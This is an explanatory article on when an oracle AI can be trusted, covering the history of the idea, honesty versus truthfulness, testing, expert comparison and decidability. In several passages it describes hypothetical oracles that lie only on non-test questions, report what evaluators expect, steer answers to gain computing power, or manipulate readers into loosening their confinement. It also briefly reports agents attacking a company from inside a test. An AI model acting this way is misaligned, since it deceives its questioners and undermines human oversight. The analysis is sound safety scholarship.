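# Trusting an oracle AI: which questions it can safely be asked

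## What an oracle AI is and what it means to trust one

An oracle AI is an AI system intended to affect the world only through its answers to questions. The people who read the answers decide what to do next, and the system does not place orders or send messages on its own. Writers on AI safety have discussed such systems since at least 2008, mainly as a way to get useful work out of an AI more intelligent than its makers while giving it few ways to do damage.

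The questioner, a person or group, has to decide whether to act on the oracle's answer. People do this without hesitation when they use a pocket calculator, but the decision is harder when a system reasons better than its users about medicine or software, because questioners usually ask what they could not work out alone. Trusting an oracle means acting on its answer without first settling the question another way. One way to reduce the risk is to restrict the questions, for instance to those that a computer could settle in principle or those whose answers somebody can check.

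### Where the idea comes from

Most accounts credit the name "oracle AI" to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. LessWrong's *Oracle AI*, a reference entry on a web forum about rationality and AI, does so outright, while EA Forum's *Oracle AI*, the corresponding entry on a forum for effective altruists, adds an "apparently". The proposal was in circulation by 2008, when the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in *Dreams of Friendliness* that every now and then someone suggests a superintelligence that answers human questions and takes no action of its own. A comment under the essay mentions that Bostrom thought the concept might be important.

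*Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012), the main paper on oracle AIs, defines an oracle as an AI that "does not act in the world except by answering questions" and reviews ways people might control one. According to LessWrong, the paper cautiously concludes that an oracle is probably safer than an AI that is free to act.

Bostrom returned to the subject in chapter 10 of his book *Superintelligence* (2014), which Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 15* (2014) summarizes page by page. The chapter sorts advanced AI systems into "castes". An oracle only answers questions. A genie carries out a command and then waits for the next one, while a sovereign acts on its own in pursuit of aims that may be long-range. A tool does not behave like an agent at all. An oracle might be a tool, or it might be an agent whose only permitted act is to answer. Bostrom holds that each caste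 could more or less do the work of the others, so the choice between them is about control. He argues that anyone who plans to confine the system securely may do better to build an oracle than a genie, denying it access to the world and asking it for blueprints instead of actions.

Armstrong (2013), in *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, added the argument that a safe oracle takes far less to specify than a safe autonomous AI. If libertarians, communists, environmentalists and various religious groups each set out to build an autonomous AI they would consider safe, each group would have to put most of its own values into the machine, and the results would differ. If they set out to build a safe oracle, they would all want an AI that stays confined and answers questions accurately. Armstrong's rough measure of how much must be specified is the length of the shortest full description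 of what the builders want, though he does not ask readers to take it too literally.

Yudkowsky had already disputed that the description is short. No physical machine can meet even a simple-sounding goal such as "have no effect on the world except by answering", because electrons move through its circuits, a spinning hard disk shifts nearby objects by tiny distances, and small disturbances can grow. The builders would have to specify which effects count. They would also have to specify what it means to answer a question as the questioner intended, which Yudkowsky regards as a large technical problem in its own right. This is why the definition at the start of this section includes the word *intended*. A weaker form of Armstrong's point still holds. Opposed groups probably would agree on what they want from an oracle, but they could agree on the goal without knowing how to build a system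 that has it.

The definition also leaves open how an oracle works internally. Yudkowsky argues that a powerful oracle must have something like goals, because it has to select good answers, and good ways of finding them, from an enormous number of bad ones. Others hope to build oracles without goals, including the designers of the Scientist AI, a proposed system that would answer with probabilities and pursue no aims of its own. An AI counts as an oracle on either view, but trust in it depends a good deal on what a questioner may assume about its workings.

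Operators use an oracle only to answer questions. This is a different restriction from "boxing" an AI, which limits what it can reach by sealing it off from networks and equipment. The two often go together, and Arbital's *Oracle*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, notes that people sometimes treat the study of one as the study of the other.

In 2026, companies mostly deploy the leading AI systems as agents, with tools that let them run code and work over networks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that about 700 OpenAI agents had joined an attack on the company Hugging Face from inside a test that was supposed to isolate them. Using such a system as an oracle therefore means taking away its tools and having it only answer questions.

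### Oracle machines are something else

The word "oracle" has an older meaning in computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies which problems a step-by-step procedure can solve. Alan Turing introduced it in his 1938 Princeton doctoral thesis. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Turing*, he described an "oracle machine" as an ordinary computing machine that can, at certain steps, call on an oracle to perform an operation that no computing machine can carry out. The oracle might, for example, determine whether any given program will ever stop. Turing did not explain the nature of this oracle "apart from saying that it cannot be a machine".

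Mathematicians use Turing's oracle to compare problems by asking what else they could solve if they had the answers to some unsolvable problem. Turing stipulated that the oracle's answers are correct, so the question of whether to trust it never comes up.

An oracle AI is a machine, so it cannot do what Turing's oracle does, and it can be wrong about matters that an ordinary program would get right. One reader of Arbital complained that borrowing the term looks like a misunderstanding of computer science. The complaint is partly justified, because the older meaning suggests an infallibility that no AI system has. Turing himself said in a 1947 talk that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent", and he proposed that a machine should sometimes give a wrong answer where a more cautious one would give none.

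### Two senses of "safe"

People who ask whether a question is safe to put to an oracle may want to know whether the answer will be true, or whether asking the question and reading the answer will cause harm. A commenter on *Dreams of Friendliness* gave an example of an answer that is true but harmful. Somebody asks the oracle how to take over the world and gets an answer that would work, which does more damage than a false answer would have.

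The oracle in this example fully meets Armstrong's description of a safe oracle, since it is confined and accurate. But Armstrong acknowledges in the same paper that owners could use an oracle for selfish or destructive ends, and that some answers might be dangerous in themselves. Bostrom also acknowledges in his chapter that people could misuse an oracle that works as intended.

An oracle can also harm a questioner who means well. An open-ended question has many true answers of different length and emphasis, and Bostrom points out that an oracle would need some way to rank them. Two accurate reports on the same vaccine can leave a health minister with opposite impressions. In a post titled *Oracle paper*, Armstrong says that most designs give the oracle a motive to manipulate people through its answers, and it could do this by choosing carefully among true statements. Writers on the subject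 worry most that an oracle could persuade its readers to give it more freedom, and several of the proposed limits on answers are meant to prevent this.

Armstrong raises two further cases in his 2013 paper. In one, a society comes to depend on its oracle so heavily that nobody dares to switch it off, which could happen even if every answer were correct. In the other, the oracle supplies a design for a brilliant technology with a harmful part that no one can detect. It is hard to say in which sense the design is unsafe, because the device may do everything the questioner asked for, and a blueprint is not true or false in the way a statement is.

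False but harmless answers are common. If an oracle names three numbers whose cubes are supposed to add up to 42, and they do not, the questioner discovers the error by doing the sum and loses only a minute.

A restriction may therefore improve one kind of safety without improving the other. A proof gives good grounds for believing a theorem but no information about how people will use it. Limiting the oracle to "yes" or "no" leaves it much less room for manipulation, but it can still give a wrong "yes" as easily as a right one.

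### Kinds of question and kinds of answer

A yes/no question family is a yes/no question with a blank in it. "Is ___ prime?" is a family, and filling the blank with 7 or 91 gives two of its members. The family has infinitely many members, but one method answers all of them for numbers above 1: divide the number by every smaller number from 2 upwards, and answer "yes" if none divides it exactly.

A method of this kind is an algorithm, a finite list of instructions, each so simple that a person or a machine can follow it without judgement. Turing made the notion exact in 1936, starting from the picture of a child's exercise book marked off in squares, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A family of questions is decidable if a single algorithm answers every member correctly in finite time. Turing also showed that some families, such as "Is this a provable proposition?", are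 undecidable.

An ordinary mathematical proof leaves out routine steps that trained readers must fill in. In a formal proof, every line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a stated rule. Checking the whole proof therefore requires no understanding of the theorem, and a fairly small program can do it.

Many practical questions can't be settled by an algorithm or a proof, and the best an oracle can offer is a probability forecast. Bostrom suggests that even an oracle confined to yes/no questions could add a few bits to its answer to show its confidence. Forecasts need a looser notion of truth, since a dry day does not refute a 70% chance of rain. People have to judge many forecasts together. Over many days with a forecast of 70%, rain should fall on about seven in ten.

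### Five sample questions

The following five questions differ in who could confirm an answer, and when.

1. *Is 42 a sum of three cubes?* The question is whether three whole numbers exist, negative ones allowed, whose cubes add up to 42. If the oracle says yes and names the numbers, anyone with a computer can confirm the answer at once. A "no" is another matter, since there are infinitely many candidates to rule out, and it would take a proof to convince a mathematician.

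2. *Does this program ever stop?* Anyone can run the program. If it does stop, they can confirm a "yes" at that moment, which may come after a second or after a million years. Running it can never confirm a "no", because a program that has not stopped yet might still do so.

3. *What profit will this company make next year?* Nobody can confirm the answer today, and nearly everybody can once the company has published its accounts.

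4. *Which of these research projects should be funded?* Years later the funder can see what came of the projects that received the money. What the rejected ones would have produced remains unknown, and two experts who have seen the same results may still disagree about which were worth paying for.

5. *Does this AI design have a hidden goal?* The system's behaviour might one day give the goal away, and that would confirm a "yes", possibly too late to be of use. No stretch of good behaviour confirms a "no", because a system with a hidden goal might behave well for just as long.

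When an answer can be checked matters as much as who can check it. An investor who asks an oracle in January to forecast a company's profit for the year will have bought or sold the shares long before the accounts appear. The accounts will come too late to help with that decision, though they will be some evidence of how far to rely on the oracle's next forecast.

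## What the questioner must assume before relying on an answer

An investor who has to buy or sell before the accounts come out cannot check the oracle's forecast in time. To act on it, the investor must make assumptions about both the oracle and themselves. The list below gives seven, each with a case in which only that assumption fails.

1. *The oracle knows the answer.* An oil company asks whether there is oil under a field. The oracle was right about the last twenty fields, but the survey data for this one happen to be misleading. It answers "yes", and the company drills a dry well.

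2. *The oracle reports what it believes.* During training, engineers rewarded an oracle whenever its verdict on a program matched their own. It now detects a flaw too subtle for them, predicts that they would pass the program, and answers "correct".

3. *The oracle reads the question as the questioner meant it.* A hospital asks which patients can go home today. The doctors mean the patients who no longer need treatment. The oracle lists everyone who could walk to a taxi.

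4. *The oracle has no stake in the effect of its answer.* The manager of a data centre asks the oracle to name a fault in the cooling system. There are several, and the oracle picks the one whose repair would give it more computing power. The fault is real, and the manager understands the answer perfectly well.

5. *The questioner can state the question exactly.* A council asks which of two bridges is safer without having decided whether it cares more about drivers or pedestrians. One bridge is safer for drivers and the other for pedestrians, so the oracle has no way to give the answer the council needs.

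6. *The questioner can check the answer or has independent grounds for believing it.* An engineer asks a new oracle whether a program ever stops. The oracle correctly answers "no", but the engineer has no proof and no record of its earlier answers. Acting on the reply would be a gamble, even though it would have paid off.

7. *The questioner can read the answer without being steered by it.* An oracle with no interest in the matter gives a new company a 60% chance of surviving for five years, and explains why in three fluent pages. The reader remembers how convincing the pages were, forgets the other 40%, and invests everything.

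Some questions need fewer assumptions than others. If an oracle is asked for three integers whose cubes add up to 42, the questioner can check the answer with arithmetic and needn't assume that the oracle is honest or competent. Most restrictions on oracles are attempts to find questions, or forms of answer, that let the questioner drop at least one assumption.

### Truthful answers and honest answers

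The first two assumptions, that the oracle knows the answer and that it reports what it believes, can fail separately. A false answer can come from an oracle that was sincerely mistaken or from one that hid what it knew, and the remedies are different. People often treat the two assumptions as one because an oracle that satisfies both will give a true answer.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) makes the distinction exact with two models of the same situation. Each model is a set of variables, such as rainfall and sunshine, with the causal links between them and their probabilities. One model describes the world as it is, and the other as the oracle represents it. The oracle's "beliefs" are the probabilities in its own model, given what it has observed. Suppose the question is about a variable Y, and the oracle answers y.

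- The answer is truthful if Y = y in the world.
- The answer is honest if, in the oracle's own model, no other value of Y is more probable than y. In symbols, P(Y = y | observations) ≥ P(Y = y′ | observations) for every possible value y′, where P stands for the oracle's probabilities.

On this definition, an honest answer is the oracle's best guess, even if that guess is probably wrong. If an oracle gives sunshine a probability of 40%, cloud 35% and fog 25%, its honest answer is "sunshine", although it puts the chance that this is wrong at 60%. Friedl and colleagues acknowledge that someone asking about an uncertain matter might instead want the probabilities themselves, which would require a different definition of honesty. The investor would usually do better to ask for the probabilities.

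The main illustration is a football referee who must decide whether a player is offside from his linesmen's reports. The linesmen are 99% accurate, and the referee trusts them. On the rare occasions when they are mistaken, his call is honest but not truthful, and nobody in his position could have done better. Suppose another referee has linesmen who are never wrong, but he believes somebody has bribed them. He overrules a correct report and gets the decision wrong, again honestly. He had all the information he needed, but he was mistaken about whether its source was reliable.

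A dishonest oracle can also give a true answer. If a referee takes a bribe to call a player offside, and wrongly believes the player is onside, his call is dishonest but correct. One true answer is therefore weak evidence that an oracle is honest.

Friedl and colleagues prove that the truthful answers and the honest answers are the same if the oracle is sufficiently well informed and sufficiently capable. To be well informed, it must have observations that always leave one value of Y with probability 1 in the true model. The referee with 99% accurate linesmen does not meet this condition, however clever he is. Capability is how close the oracle comes to the best possible results when conditions change. For example, if the wind gauge at a weather station jams at zero, a capable oracle stops repeating "no wind" and works out the wind from the other instruments.

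The proof uses Richens and Everitt's earlier theorem that, roughly, a system can come close to the best results under all such changes only if its model is close to the true one. As the oracle's model improves, its probability for the true value of Y approaches 1. Once that probability passes one half, no other value can be more probable, so the oracle's best guess is always correct.

These conditions are hard to meet. In January nobody has information that determines a company's profit for the year, so even a perfect forecaster will sometimes be honest and wrong. The theorem also doesn't cover cases where the answer changes what it describes. And it assumes that the oracle has enough computing power to make the best possible use of its own model. This assumption can fail in mathematics, where an oracle may have all the information it needs to derive an answer but not enough time.

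Developers usually can't read an oracle's beliefs directly, so they have to reward it for answers that turn out to be true. This can encourage honesty, because if the checks are infallible, an oracle can expect the most reward from giving the answer it thinks most probable. But Friedl and colleagues prove that no training method based only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee an honest system, even if the feedback is never wrong.

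### Asking questions with known answers

The obvious way to test an oracle is to ask it questions whose answers the questioner already knows. Suppose it answers 300 of them, all correctly. If it errs on a fraction p of all questions, and its errors are independent, the chance of n correct answers in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. An oracle with a 1% error rate would have a chance of 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%, of a perfect score, and a less accurate one would have a smaller chance. A statistician would therefore put the error rate below about 1% "with 95% confidence".

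In general, n correct answers in a row bound the error rate p at about 3/n, with 95% confidence. This comes from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, and the 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Bounding the error rate at one in a thousand takes about 3,000 correct answers in a row, and one in a million takes about three million.

The rule holds only if the test questions are a random sample of the questions that will matter later and the errors are independent. Rewording each of ten questions thirty times makes 300 questions, but they may provide little more evidence than the original ten, and ten correct answers give an upper bound of about 26% on the error rate. Questions with known answers are also usually easier than the ones people would want an oracle to answer.

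There is a worse problem. Suppose the questioner thinks, before any testing, that there is a 10% chance that the oracle will answer every test question correctly and lie on the real ones, and a 90% chance that it is honest and always right. Either oracle is certain to pass. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, the chance of having the selective liar after the test is

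(0.1 × 1) / (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 1) = 0.1.

It was 10% before the test and it is 10% now, and three million further questions would not move it.

Testing screens out an oracle that is merely careless. The table also includes one that gets 1% of all questions wrong, whether or not they are tests.

| Kind of oracle | Probability before the test | Chance of passing 300 questions | Probability after passing |
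|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and always right | 45% | 100% | 79% |
| Wrong on 1% of all questions | 45% | 4.9% | 4% |
| Right on tests, lies on real questions | 10% | 100% | 17% |

The odds of a selective liar relative to an honest oracle are still 2 to 9 after the test. The selective liar's share of the total probability has risen because the test has nearly eliminated the careless oracle, which would have answered most real questions correctly. With these numbers, the probability of a false answer to the next real question is more than one in six, up from about one in ten before the test.

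The 1% bound depends on test questions and real questions being alike to the oracle, and here they are not. This can happen even if the oracle isn't scheming. Friedl and colleagues consider a system trained on a human engineer's verdicts to judge whether programs are correct. Even if every verdict is right, the system might learn to predict either whether a program is correct or what the engineer would conclude. Its answers will be the same either way for programs the engineer can assess. They will differ for programs with flaws too subtle for the engineer to detect, which are the programs people would most want its help with.

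In the comments on Stuart_Armstrong's 2012 forum post *Safe questions to ask an Oracle?*, a reader called moridinamael suggested starting with questions whose answers are already known, reasoning that the oracle never knows whether a question is a test of its honesty or a real request. If the oracle really couldn't tell, testing would work very well. An oracle that lies on 5% of questions would have about two chances in ten million of passing 300 tests.

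So the proposal depends on the oracle being unable to tell test questions from real ones. The oracle might recognise a test because the answer is in a textbook, or because the question is too easy for anyone to need help with. A laboratory could use its unpublished results, which would be harder to spot. But it cannot test the oracle on questions that no human can answer, because it would not know how to mark them.

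Tests need less disguise when they are forecasts, because a question somebody asks for real use also becomes a test once the outcome is known. Even so, an oracle could answer honestly for years and lie the one time a great deal depended on its answer.

### Comparing several oracles

Another old proposal is to ask several oracles the same question and see whether they agree. Disagreement is useful without any further assumption because it shows that at least one oracle is wrong, but agreement is harder to interpret.

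Suppose oracle A answers "yes" 90% of the time when the true answer is yes, and 10% of the time when it is no. A questioner who starts out thinking both answers equally likely should give "yes" a probability of 90% after hearing it from A. If oracle B is just as accurate and makes its errors independently, a second "yes" raises the probability to almost 99%. If B is an exact copy of A, it was certain to repeat the "yes", so the probability stays at 90%. In an intermediate case, where B repeats A's correct "yes" 95% of the time and A's mistaken "yes" 80% of the time, its agreement raises the probability only to about 91%.

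The philosopher Alvin Goldman worked out the general condition for human experts. As Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, shows, B's agreement adds evidence only if

P(B answers yes | A answers yes, and yes is true) > P(B answers yes | A answers yes, and yes is false).

B's agreement with A can be worthless as evidence even if B often disagrees with A. If B agrees with A 40% of the time when A is right and 40% of the time when A is wrong, its agreement is no evidence that A is right. Goldman compares such cases to a rumour, which does not become more credible when another person repeats it.

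He describes two ways B could meet the condition. B might reach its answer by a separate route, such as its own experiments, or it might examine A's reasons critically and be ready to reject them. It is hard to know whether two AI systems meet the condition, even if they come from different companies, because systems that learned from much the same texts probably share many of their mistakes. If two systems both learned to imitate the same engineer's verdicts, they would agree on every flawed program that the engineer would have passed. A majority vote can mislead for the same reason. Four oracles with a common source of error may deserve less weight than one that disagrees with them and doesn't share that source.

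In *When experts disagree*, Coady accepts that counting experts is often a bad idea, but disputes the principle that agreement without independence is worthless. He argues that the formal proof of this principle depends on an illegitimate assumption and that the examples are unconvincing. His argument has some force for human experts, since a follower who took care over whom to follow provides some evidence about the leader. It helps less when comparing copies of one oracle, because the copies have not chosen whom to follow.

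A questioner who compares answers from several oracles must also assume that the oracles don't share a goal that giving the same false answer would serve. Even if each answer is true and harmless on its own, several answers together may do harm.

### How novices judge experts

Long before computers, Socrates asked in Plato's *Charmides* whether one man can tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one. Goldman defines a novice as someone who either has no opinions about the expert's subject or does not trust those opinions enough to judge the expert by them. The philosopher John Hardwig concluded that a novice's trust in an expert must be blind. Goldman is more hopeful, and he lists five kinds of evidence a novice might use to choose between rival experts: the rivals' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by other experts (including formal credentials), the rivals'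 interests and biases, and their track records.

An expert's argument is less useful to a novice than it looks, because only another expert could assess most of its steps. Still, if one expert in a debate has a reply to every objection and the other has none, that is some evidence that the first knows more. Goldman warns against reading much into quick, smooth replies, which skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can also produce. Smoothness is an even poorer guide with a language model, which can write just as fluently when it is wrong.

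Credentials rest on the judgement of other experts. The nearest equivalent for an oracle is a good rating from an organisation that tests AI systems. But if the testers asked questions with known answers, their rating has the same weakness as any other test of that kind.

A novice can often find out about an expert's interests. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A reader who cannot follow the pharmacology can still look up who paid for the research. With an oracle, the reader can look up which company owns it and how that company makes money. This reveals little about any aims the system acquired in training, which is where a motive to manipulate its users would come from. A whole field of experts can also share a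 bias, in which case consulting more of them does not help.

The best evidence is usually a track record. A novice can score an expert's past answers without having known the right ones at the time because, as Goldman points out, a claim can be beyond a novice at one time and obvious later. In 2000 hardly anyone could have worked out whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether there is one. Likewise, people who could not have repaired an air conditioner can tell that it works again. Many such successes are also hard to attribute to luck, as when a doctor picks an effective medicine out of tens of thousands.

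Like a human expert, an oracle can build a track record through forecasts that come true and repairs that work. The record is good evidence that the oracle knows its subject, but weaker evidence that its next answer will be honest, because the next question may give it a reason to lie that earlier ones did not. Novices also face this difficulty with human experts, but they have a fair idea of what tempts people to lie.

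Often there is no track record to consult. Goldman gives the example of a juror, who cannot leave the courtroom to check the expert witnesses' past performance. He suggests that trust in proven experts can extend to the people they have trained, who are likely to have learned their methods. It is unclear how far this applies to AI, because a company may replace its oracle with a new version every few months, and each version's record covers only its own answers.

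### Why no question is safe in itself

On 27 January 2012, Stuart Armstrong published a post on behalf of the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford, inviting readers to suggest safe questions to ask an oracle. A commenter, Wei Dai, objected that this was a bad question because the risk comes from the oracle and its users together. In Wei Dai's view, the risk depends at least on the oracle's design, its goals, the background knowledge it can access, how people contain it, what they ask, and what they do with the answers. Because these factors interact, a question that is safe in one setting may be unsafe in another.

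The rest of the discussion supports his point. One reader offered "What is 1 + 1?" as a question that could hardly do harm. Another wondered whether the oracle might use every resource it could get to search for a contradiction in the basic rules of arithmetic before answering. The first replied that nobody would have reason to build an oracle like that. They were disagreeing about the oracle's design more than about the question.

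A third reader proposed adding to each question a limit of 100 kilowatt-hours on the energy the oracle could use to answer it. Stuart_Armstrong replied that an oracle could reorganise a good deal of the world with that much energy, or build something else to do the work for it. He added that the limit is not well defined, for much the same reason Yudkowsky gave against forbidding an oracle to affect anything except through its answers.

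How the answer will be used can matter just as much. "Does this program ever stop?" is harmless when a student asks it out of curiosity, but not when the program controls an insulin pump and the manufacturer plans to skip its own tests if the oracle gives the answer the manufacturer wants. The oracle's background information matters too, because an oracle that has processed the manufacturer's email can identify which answer that is.

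The commenter grouchymusicologist thought the only safe questions might be those that the questioner is sure a computer can work out with reasonable effort, or that the oracle could easily prove unsolvable. This would limit how much work an oracle has an excuse to do, but it restricts only the questions and leaves the other five items on Wei Dai's list unchanged.

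## What restricting the oracle to decidable questions secures

The suggestion to ask only what a computer can surely work out can be made exact by accepting a question only if it belongs to a decidable family, such as "Is ___ prime?". There is a good case for this rule. A questioner who can put a question in this form has stated it exactly, unlike the council with its two bridges. The family's algorithm also reaches "yes" or "no" for every member in a finite number of steps. Each question therefore has a definite answer, which does not depend on how people react to it, and the oracle does not need to search for ever or demand more and more computers.

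The rule also makes it possible to expose a false answer, which can't be excused as bad luck the way a wrong forecast can. If an oracle calls 91 prime, anyone can find the mistake by dividing by 7. For a number with thousands of digits, somebody could in principle run a primality test and compare the results.

These advantages are real as long as somebody knows the algorithm and can run it. Decidability guarantees only that the algorithm exists.

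### Any single question is decidable

Restricting the oracle to decidable questions does not exclude any single question, because decidability is a property of families of questions. For example, Goldbach's conjecture is the claim that every even number from 4 upwards is a sum of two primes, as in 10 = 3 + 7. It dates from 1742, and nobody has proved or refuted it. Suppose one program always prints "yes" and another always prints "no". One of them correctly answers whether the conjecture is true. The question is therefore decidable even though nobody knows which program is correct, because the definition requires only that an algorithm giving the right answer exists.

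The same argument works for lists of questions. Ten yes/no questions have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sets of answers, and a program that stores the right set decides all ten. People will only ask an oracle a finite number of questions, so the argument covers everything they could ask, including questions about next year's profits, provided each question has a definite answer.

The rule therefore excludes questions only if the questioner must name an infinite family of questions and an algorithm proved to decide it. This version of the rule can forbid harmless questions. Nobody knows whether "Is ___ a sum of three cubes?" is a decidable family. A number that leaves a remainder of 4 or 5 when divided by 9 is never such a sum, and many mathematicians suspect that every other whole number is. If they are right, dividing by 9 decides the family. Until somebody proves it, a questioner who follows the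 rule strictly could not ask about 42, although a computer can immediately check whether the cubes of three given numbers add up to 42.

### A decidable question can take too long

Presburger arithmetic is a decidable family of statements that no one can fully use. The statements are about the whole numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, and they involve addition but never multiply one unknown by another. One example is "Every number is either y + y or y + y + 1 for some number y." Mojżesz Presburger showed in 1929 that a single algorithm can determine whether each such statement is true.

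In 1974 Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin proved that every algorithm for this family is sometimes extremely slow. There is a constant c greater than 0 such that, for every sufficiently large n, some statement n symbols long takes more than

2^(2^(cn))

steps. If c were 1/10, some statement of 100 symbols would take more than 2¹⁰²⁴ steps, or about 10³⁰⁸. A computer that performed 10¹⁸ steps a second would have completed fewer than 10³⁶ since the Big Bang. Fischer and Rabin's bound also applies to the length of proofs, so for some statements the oracle could not supply a proof short enough for anyone to store. The bound concerns the hardest statements of each length, and computers settle many useful ones quickly. But a questioner who receives a bare "true" for one of the hard ones has no way to check it.

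A time limit makes a question about a program's behavior decidable, but answering it can still take about as long as running the program. Suppose the question is whether a program performs some forbidden action, such as deleting a certain file, within its first T steps. Anyone can find out by running the program in isolation for T steps and watching. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, proves that no checker that is always right can be much faster than this on every program. The proof uses a program that runs the checker on the program's own code, deletes the file if the checker answers "safe", and does nothing if it answers "unsafe". If the checker replies well before step T, the program has time to delete the file within the limit, so either answer is wrong.

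Pérez-Acle also wrote eight such checkers and tested each on a program designed to defeat it. Only the checker that ran its program for the whole time limit got the answer right. Running a program for half the limit failed every time.

Every question about a real computer is decidable, because a machine with m bits of memory has only 2^m possible states and so must eventually stop or repeat itself. This is little reassurance, since a machine with only 100 bits already has about 10³⁰ states to go through.

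### Some undecidable questions have answers that people can check

The standard example of an undecidable family is the halting problem, "Does program ___ ever stop?" No algorithm decides it. Suppose an algorithm D did. A programmer could then write a program G that runs D on G's own code. If D outputs "it stops", G goes into an endless loop, and if D outputs "it never stops", G stops at once. Either output is false, so D cannot exist.

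The rule would therefore forbid questions about whether programs stop. That would be a mistake, because some of the answers are easy to check.

Suppose the oracle says that a program stops after 5,000 steps. The questioner can check this without trusting the oracle by running the program for 5,000 steps. If it is still running then, the claim was false, although the program might stop later. Without the number, the questioner would not know when to give up waiting. The check is practical only if the number is small enough. At a billion steps a second, 10¹² steps take about 17 minutes, and 10³⁰ steps take about 30 trillion years. For a program that runs that long, the oracle would have to offer a proof that it stops.

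Suppose the oracle is asked whether a program ever stops, answers "no", and gives a proof. If the program starts a counter at 1, keeps adding 2, and stops when the counter reaches 100, the proof is that the counter is always odd. Sometimes the oracle only has to name two steps, and a short run is enough to confirm the "no". If a program that takes no input is in exactly the same state at step 900 as at step 400, it will repeat the same 500 steps forever.

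The difficult case is a "no" without a proof. A programmer can turn Goldbach's conjecture into a program that checks the even numbers from 4 upward and stops at the first that is not a sum of two primes. According to Pérez-Acle, nobody knows of such a number below 4 × 10¹⁸. If the oracle says that the program never stops, it has in effect said that the conjecture is true without giving any grounds for believing it, and running the program cannot supply those grounds.

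The questioner cannot get around this by demanding a proof with every "no". In any fixed formal system that proves only true statements, some programs that run for ever have no proof that they do. If every such program had a proof, an algorithm could run any given program while checking all possible proofs, shortest first, until either the program stopped or the proof turned up. That algorithm would decide the halting problem, which is impossible.

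A family of questions is semi-decidable if an algorithm eventually confirms every true "yes" and never confirms a false one, but may run for ever when the answer is "no". The halting problem is an example. Whether a family is decidable is a poor guide to whether a questioner can check a particular answer (see the table).

| Question | Answer | Is the family decidable? | Can the questioner check the answer? |
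|---|---|---|---|
| Is 91 prime? | No, it is 7 × 13 | Yes | Yes, by multiplying |
| Is this long statement about addition true? | Yes | Yes | Possibly not in the lifetime of the universe |
| Does this program stop? | Yes, after 5,000 steps | No | Yes, by running it |
| Does the Goldbach program stop? | No | No | Not at present |

To rely on an answer without trusting the oracle, a questioner must be able to check it with the time, tools and knowledge available. In *The NP genie*, the computer scientist Aaronson imagines a genie that can answer only by pointing to ordinary evidence. Once people know where to look, any competent person who examines the evidence can see the answer without trusting the genie. Sometimes the genie provides no evidence.

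Whether a questioner can check an answer depends on the answer as well as the question, so the questioner often cannot tell in advance. It also depends on who is asking, since a proof that a logician can verify with a proof checker may be useless to a hospital manager. If asking does no harm, a questioner can let the oracle attempt an undecidable question and act only if the answer comes with evidence the questioner can check.

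### Statements that the axioms do not settle

If a program runs forever and a formal system cannot prove this, the system cannot prove that the program stops either, as long as it proves only true statements. The statement that the program stops is then independent of the system's axioms, meaning that they neither prove nor refute it.

For example, a program could list every proof from ZFC, the axioms of set theory that most mathematicians accept as the basis of their subject, and stop if it found a proof that 0 = 1. If the axioms are consistent, the program runs for ever, but Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that the axioms cannot prove that it does.

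The best-known independent statement is the continuum hypothesis, the claim that no set is larger than the set of whole numbers and smaller than the set of real numbers. Gödel showed that ZFC cannot refute it, and in 1963 Paul Cohen showed that ZFC cannot prove it, assuming in both cases that ZFC is consistent. Mathematicians disagree about whether the hypothesis has a truth value at all. An oracle that answered "true" would be taking a side in that philosophical dispute, and the questioner could not tell this from the answer. A better reply is that the standard axioms do not settle the question, with Gödel's and Cohen's proofs attached.

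A statement such as Goldbach's conjecture would be true if it were independent of the axioms. If the conjecture were false, some even number would be a counterexample, and checking that number with ordinary arithmetic would refute the conjecture. So an oracle that proved the axioms cannot refute the conjecture would have proved it true. An independent statement can therefore have a definite answer.

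An oracle also needs to distinguish "the axioms do not settle this" from "I don't know". "I don't know" means that the oracle has not found an answer, but "the axioms do not settle this" is a claim about all possible proofs, so it needs a proof of its own. That proof has to start from some further assumption, because axioms that leave a statement open must be consistent (inconsistent axioms prove everything), and ZFC cannot prove its own consistency. Gödel's and Cohen's results are checkable because they are conditional on ZFC being consistent. The questioner can avoid some confusion by naming the axioms in the question and asking whether the statement follows from them.

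### Why an accurate oracle must be able to say "I don't know"

An oracle AI is a program, so the halting problem shows that it must sometimes decline to answer if it is never to be wrong. If it answered "yes" or "no" to every question about whether a program stops, a programmer could use it in place of D to build G, and its answer about G would be false.

Panigrahy and Sharan (2026) prove in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning* that an oracle may also have to decline questions that people can answer.

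- A system is *accurate* if it never gives a wrong answer, although it may say "don't know".
- A group of people *trusts* a system if everyone in the group assumes that it is accurate.
- A system has *human-level reasoning* if, whenever a human has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system has some chance above zero of solving it too.

No system can have all three properties. The simplest proof considers an oracle A that always replies. A programmer writes a program P that runs A on P's own code. If A answers "P stops", P loops forever, and on any other reply P stops. An accurate A can never answer "P stops", because that answer would make itself false, so P stops. Anyone who assumes that A is accurate can therefore prove that P stops, but A itself has to say "don't know". The full proof also covers oracles that behave randomly or sometimes fail to reply, by having the program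 examine a finite record of A's working.

A cannot simply copy the human's reasoning. If it concluded from its own accuracy that P stops, and said so, P would loop and the answer would be wrong. A different oracle could safely give the answer, because P does not run that one. Engineers could also train a new version of A to handle P, but Panigrahy and Sharan point out that somebody could then write a similar program for the new version. The result therefore does not show that people reason better than machines in general. The philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose used Gödel's theorem to argue for something like that. Their critics replied that people cannot be certain their own reasoning is sound.

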